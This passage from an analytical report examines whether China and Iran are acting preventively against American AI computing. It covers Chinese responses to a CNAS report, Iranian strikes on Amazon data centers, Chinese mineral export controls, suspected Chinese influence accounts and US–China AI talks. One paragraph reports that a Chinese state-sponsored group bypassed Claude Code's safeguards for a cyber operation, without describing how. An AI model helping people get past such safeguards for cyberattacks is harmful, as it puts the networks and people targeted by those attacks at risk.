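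He also does not think China clearly has a program to attack. He interprets China's approach to AGI through four "lenses" and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He writes that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. An American analyst deciding whether China has a state AGI program therefore faces much the same difficulty as a Chinese analyst looking at Portsmouth.

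That Chinese analyst could be interested in a passage where Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation. China fits the description of the laggard better for now, since American companies led by some months when Stokes wrote, though Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States in a future where China has AGI. Stokes was not advising China, and supporters of MAIM had already made the general argument for sabotage in 2025.

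### How Chinese commentators replied

The nationalist news site Guancha covered the report on September 4 under a headline that began "reckless in the extreme". The phrase came from William Hartung, an American at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, who had warned that bombing Chinese data centers could start a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha wrote that Stokes had used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank report is not a US government decision, but said that discussing strikes so openly would still poison the atmosphere.

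The same article states the general principle that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. Guancha directed this at Washington, but applied consistently, it would also rule out a Chinese attack on an American data center if the only reason were that the US was ahead.

In a video from Kankan News the next day, Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI research institute objected to treating AGI like a nuclear weapon that one country must keep from another. Peng said AGI will be a foundation for nearly all future technology, much as the internet is now, and nobody calls the internet a weapon. Peng thought the American proposal showed impatience. Earlier Chinese critics of the Manhattan Project comparison had mostly objected that Genesis was too open, too poorly funded or too dependent on companies. Peng's objection would apply even to a secret, well-funded program. It also serves the interests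 of a country that wants to build AGI without interference.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times with a large online following, was far more belligerent. Hu (2026) warned readers not to dismiss Stokes as a lone fantasist, because people like him move between think tanks and government. Hu thinks Washington might attack if other methods failed to hold China back, it believed it could destroy the data centers, and it expected China not to hit back. His article tries to convince Washington that China would hit back.

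Hu wrote that if the United States ever bombed Chinese data centers, China should treat it as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He said China should first choose targets among American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, but that this would not be enough and it should also strike the American homeland. He suggested fitting an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, at a cost of a few hundred million yuan (tens of millions of dollars). He also wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, a number the Pentagon expects it to pass by 2030.

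Under Hu's plan, China would attack American data centers only in retaliation, after American weapons had hit Chinese soil, no matter how close the data centers' owners were to AGI. Hu mentions AGI only as the Americans' reason for attacking, and does not mention Genesis or the federal sites. He says he does not want a war and thinks a firmer Chinese attitude makes one less likely.

His threat would give Washington more to lose by attacking, as deterrence is supposed to. But it is dangerous because American radar operators could not see what kind of warhead an approaching missile carried, and might have to assume the worst.

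Hu wrote that he was speaking as a private person, and that officials in both countries avoid playing out a showdown in public. Chinese censors let the article appear, so its views are permissible, but they are not necessarily policy. Hu also hoped that a Chinese think tank would answer CNAS with tit-for-tat recommendations. A Chinese exercise on when to stop American AGI would be such an answer, and would come much closer to a case for prevention than anything Hu wrote.

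Chinese scholars had already described preventive pressure as something Washington applies to China. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, and Wang Biye, a graduate student there, argue that the United States has been conducting technology competition like a war (Cai and Wang, 2025). They sort American measures into four categories from military strategy: attrition, denial, punishment and risk. Their main examples of an effort to preserve American dominance by holding China back are export controls, technology alliances and limits on investment. They want China to respond actively, but to aim for steadier relations and a healthier world order in technology.

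None of these writers argues for acting first against American computing. Victor Gao came closer to a preventive aim when he vowed that China would never allow any country to dominate AI, but his method was to spread open-source models.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Iran has bombed American-owned data centers. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Intercept (2026) reports that a few days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with explosive drones, in the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. Amazon said the strikes and fires damaged buildings and disrupted power. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts two sites hit in the Emirates and one in Bahrain.

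The attacks continued into April, according to a timeline from Georgia Tech. On March 31, Iranian state media named at least a dozen American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, but also Dell, HP and Cisco. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. The companies on the list seem to have been chosen more because they were famous American technology firms than because they were close to AGI.

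Iran's opponents also treated data centers as targets. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. The attackers said the bank handled the Revolutionary Guards' payroll, according to China News Service (2026), a Chinese state news agency.

A second round of attacks came in July, after President Trump declared that a ceasefire had ended. On July 21, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not confirm this at the time. China News Service later reported that satellite pictures showed severe damage at two Amazon sites and that repairs would probably take months, so the claim was at worst an exaggeration.

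Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they were answering American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Kartashov (2026), in Russia's government newspaper, cites Iranian television for a slightly broader explanation, that the attack answered American strikes on construction sites and civilian areas. Both outlets belong to the Russian state, which is friendly to Iran, but they were relaying Iran's own explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* adds that the Guards also claimed attacks on American military sites in Jordan. The Guards presented the data center as one of several targets in a war already under way.

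Both times, Iran said it was retaliating. Military use may help explain why it chose Amazon. China News Service, citing the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reports that Amazon's cloud hosts Pentagon AI systems. It says the Israeli military uses Amazon's cloud too. Some commentators conclude that Iran had understood how far the American war effort depends on commercial computing. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but it differs from a fear of AGI, because a country can want to hinder the bombing raids it faces without believing that its target is building AGI.

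The attacks would also have been a poor way to slow American AGI research, since these sites mainly sold cloud services to customers across the Middle East. The sites had no connection with Energy Department land.

A legal analysis published by Just Security concludes that Iran started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombing them. Anyone who attacks an American company's data center abroad therefore enters into conflict with the host country as well as the company. The analysis sets aside whether Iran had any right to use force there, because the rules on what may be targeted apply equally to an aggressor and its victim.

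CSIS responded to the strikes by proposing that Washington treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, though it did not specify which companies. That would give a private data center campus in Texas some of the protection that an Army post has. It might also strengthen suspicious governments' view that US AI computing is a new Manhattan Project, since Washington would be promising to fight for data centers it describes as private business.

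The Chinese agency wrote in its headline that Iran had found America's vital spot. The headline shows that Chinese readers have learned how easily missiles can wreck a data center, but admiring Iran's choice of target in wartime is very different from proposing that China attack the same kind of target in peacetime.

### China's mineral controls

China has put its strongest open pressure on American technology by restricting mineral exports. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, saying the chips would help the Chinese armed forces. This was itself preventive pressure, aimed at a military advantage that China did not yet have. In 2023, China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, metals that electronics firms need. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules again, China banned exports of both metals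 to the United States and of all dual-use goods to American military users. China added controls on seven rare earth metals in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

The rules China's Commerce Ministry issued on October 9, 2025, were the first of these measures to mention AI. They covered Chinese rare earths and many products that foreign companies make with them. The ministry said it would normally refuse exports to foreign military users and would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or developing "AI with potential military uses".

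That clause is the closest China has come to an official measure against a rival's AI on military grounds, but it falls short of a response to a state AGI program. It applied to buyers in every country, did not mention AGI, and provided for review instead of a ban. It was also very broad, because almost any capable model has potential military uses. A developer on government land at Paducah would have faced the same review as one on private land in Dallas, unless its customer was the Army.

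The ministry cited national security, saying that some foreign organizations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users. The timing suggests that trade was also a reason. Washington had just extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Trump and Xi were about to meet. After they met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended the October rules for a year and separately lifted its ban on gallium and germanium sales for about as long. China would be very unlikely to have given up its main source of leverage for a trade truce if it thought the minerals were supporting an American bid for supremacy.

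China did not suspend the ban on dual-use exports to American military users. This suggests that it cares most about whether a customer is civilian or military. The suspension of the October rules ran until November 10, 2026, unless the two governments extended it.

### Online campaigns against data centers

Other pressure is harder to classify because nobody admits to it. In June 2026, American AI industry groups accused Chinese-linked accounts of stirring up local opposition to data centers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). OpenAI then reported that a cluster of accounts from China had posted messages against data centers. In July, the New York Times reported that Alethea, a company that tracks such campaigns, had found scores of articles and posts on the subject and concluded that China, Russia and, to a lesser extent, Iran were using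 state media to turn data centers into "a domestic fracture point".

The clearest numbers come from the social network X, which identified 200,000 accounts in an investigation of suspected Chinese influence operations, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. If slowing American AI was a priority for whoever ran the accounts, they used very few of them for it, though a few accounts can sometimes reach many people.

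Several of the accusers also have something to gain. OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns X, both want to build data centers, and companies facing local opposition have a reason to blame it on foreigners. Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted claims that the Chinese government funds the protests, and thought that any foreign interference was probably adding to an existing dispute. Owen (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the accusations more seriously in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* Owen points out that Beijing subsidizes data centers at home while actors linked to the Communist Party amplify opposition to them in America, and welcomes the inquiries that House Republicans have opened.

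China's *Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to the science ministry, has more than once rejected the charge that China is behind American opposition to data centers. Tang (2026), in *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?*, blames rising electricity prices for the opposition. Gong and Hu (2026), in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, reply to OpenAI and to Senator Tom Cotton, who had asked the Justice Department to investigate. They write that none of the accusers offers any evidence. OpenAI and X both described particular groups of accounts, so that claim is too strong, but identifying an account as Chinese does not establish who pays for it.

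If the Chinese government does run these accounts, it is trying to hinder American AI through the mildest form of preventive pressure, but it has not said why. Possible motives include fear of a state AGI program, commercial advantage, and a habit of making any quarrel among Americans worse. The posts would look the same in each case, so we can't infer the motive from their likely effect on construction. Alethea's description best fits the last motive, because the company expects the same methods to work on whatever local dispute comes next.

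### Hacking

On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. They said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they call QTFY, had built and run the platforms, and that Chinese state hackers had used them against American critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the announcement lacked evidence and accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time and preparing to disrupt it.

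Feng also quotes an unnamed Chinese security expert as saying that an American hacking group called NightEagle had been stealing secrets from Chinese semiconductor, quantum technology and AI companies. The expert said the group began attacking organizations that used China's large models when that industry took off. Nobody outside China seems to have endorsed the charge, but Beijing can use it to describe itself as the victim of the campaign that Americans accuse it of waging.

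The American accusation in August was about general infrastructure. Data centers need power and water, so an attack on utilities could stop them too, but that does not mean the hackers were targeting AI. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden itself in power, water, transport and communications networks so it could disrupt them in a crisis. Some of the intrusions were already at least five years old, so they began before the AI building boom. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had made veiled remarks about these attacks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan.

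Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes another case, from November 2025, when Anthropic attributed a cyber operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The hackers' tool matters more here than their targets, because they were using American computing and would have gained nothing by breaking it.

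| Action | Who | Ground given | Aimed at US AI computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks on Amazon sites in the Gulf, March and April 2026 | Iran | Retaliation for American and Israeli bombing | At American cloud computing, some of it with military users |
| Missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain, July 2026 | Iran | Retaliation for American strikes, including on Darkhovin | As above |
| Rare earth rules, October 2025 | China | National security and military use, during a trade dispute | In part, through the clause on military AI |
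| Posts against data centers, 2026 | Accounts that X and OpenAI link to China | None; Chinese state media deny involvement | Yes, by encouraging opposition to construction |
| Intrusions into infrastructure, announced August 2026 | A group that Washington links to the Chinese state | None; China denies it | Not specifically |

### Talking instead

The US and Chinese governments have also held talks on AI, beginning in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI. CNAS notes that the two leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

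By early September, the United States and China were preparing a formal dialogue on AI safety for the middle of the month, with AI-driven cyberattacks on the agenda, the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Trump and Xi were due to meet on September 24. Reuters called the dialogue the first formal one of its kind, presumably because the Geneva meeting took place under a different president. The best outcome Stokes expected was for both sides to call the talks constructive. The searches did not cover the results of either September meeting, so the evidence here shows only that the two governments decided to talk.

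Even that decision is a clue to how China saw its options. Its leaders had had almost ten months to study Genesis and a year to study the siting program, and they chose a channel that Washington could use as easily as they could. The reported agenda topic is a danger that both countries face, not a demand that the Americans build fewer data centers or keep them off nuclear land. If Beijing had decided that Portsmouth was the start of a bid for supremacy, it would probably have wanted limits on US computing near the top of the agenda, perhaps in exchange for limits on its own. Stokes advised making sure that AGI is on the agenda, which suggests that he could not assume it would be.

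Hostile governments can still negotiate. Washington and Moscow held talks on nuclear weapons for decades while spying on each other's arsenals, and the August accusations about hacking and fake accounts came only weeks before the planned dialogue. A government could also use talks to buy time. But Lin Jian did not use the hacking dispute as a reason to call off the dialogue. When he rejected the FBI's charges, he also urged the United States to deal with cybersecurity through "equal-footed dialogue and consultation with China".
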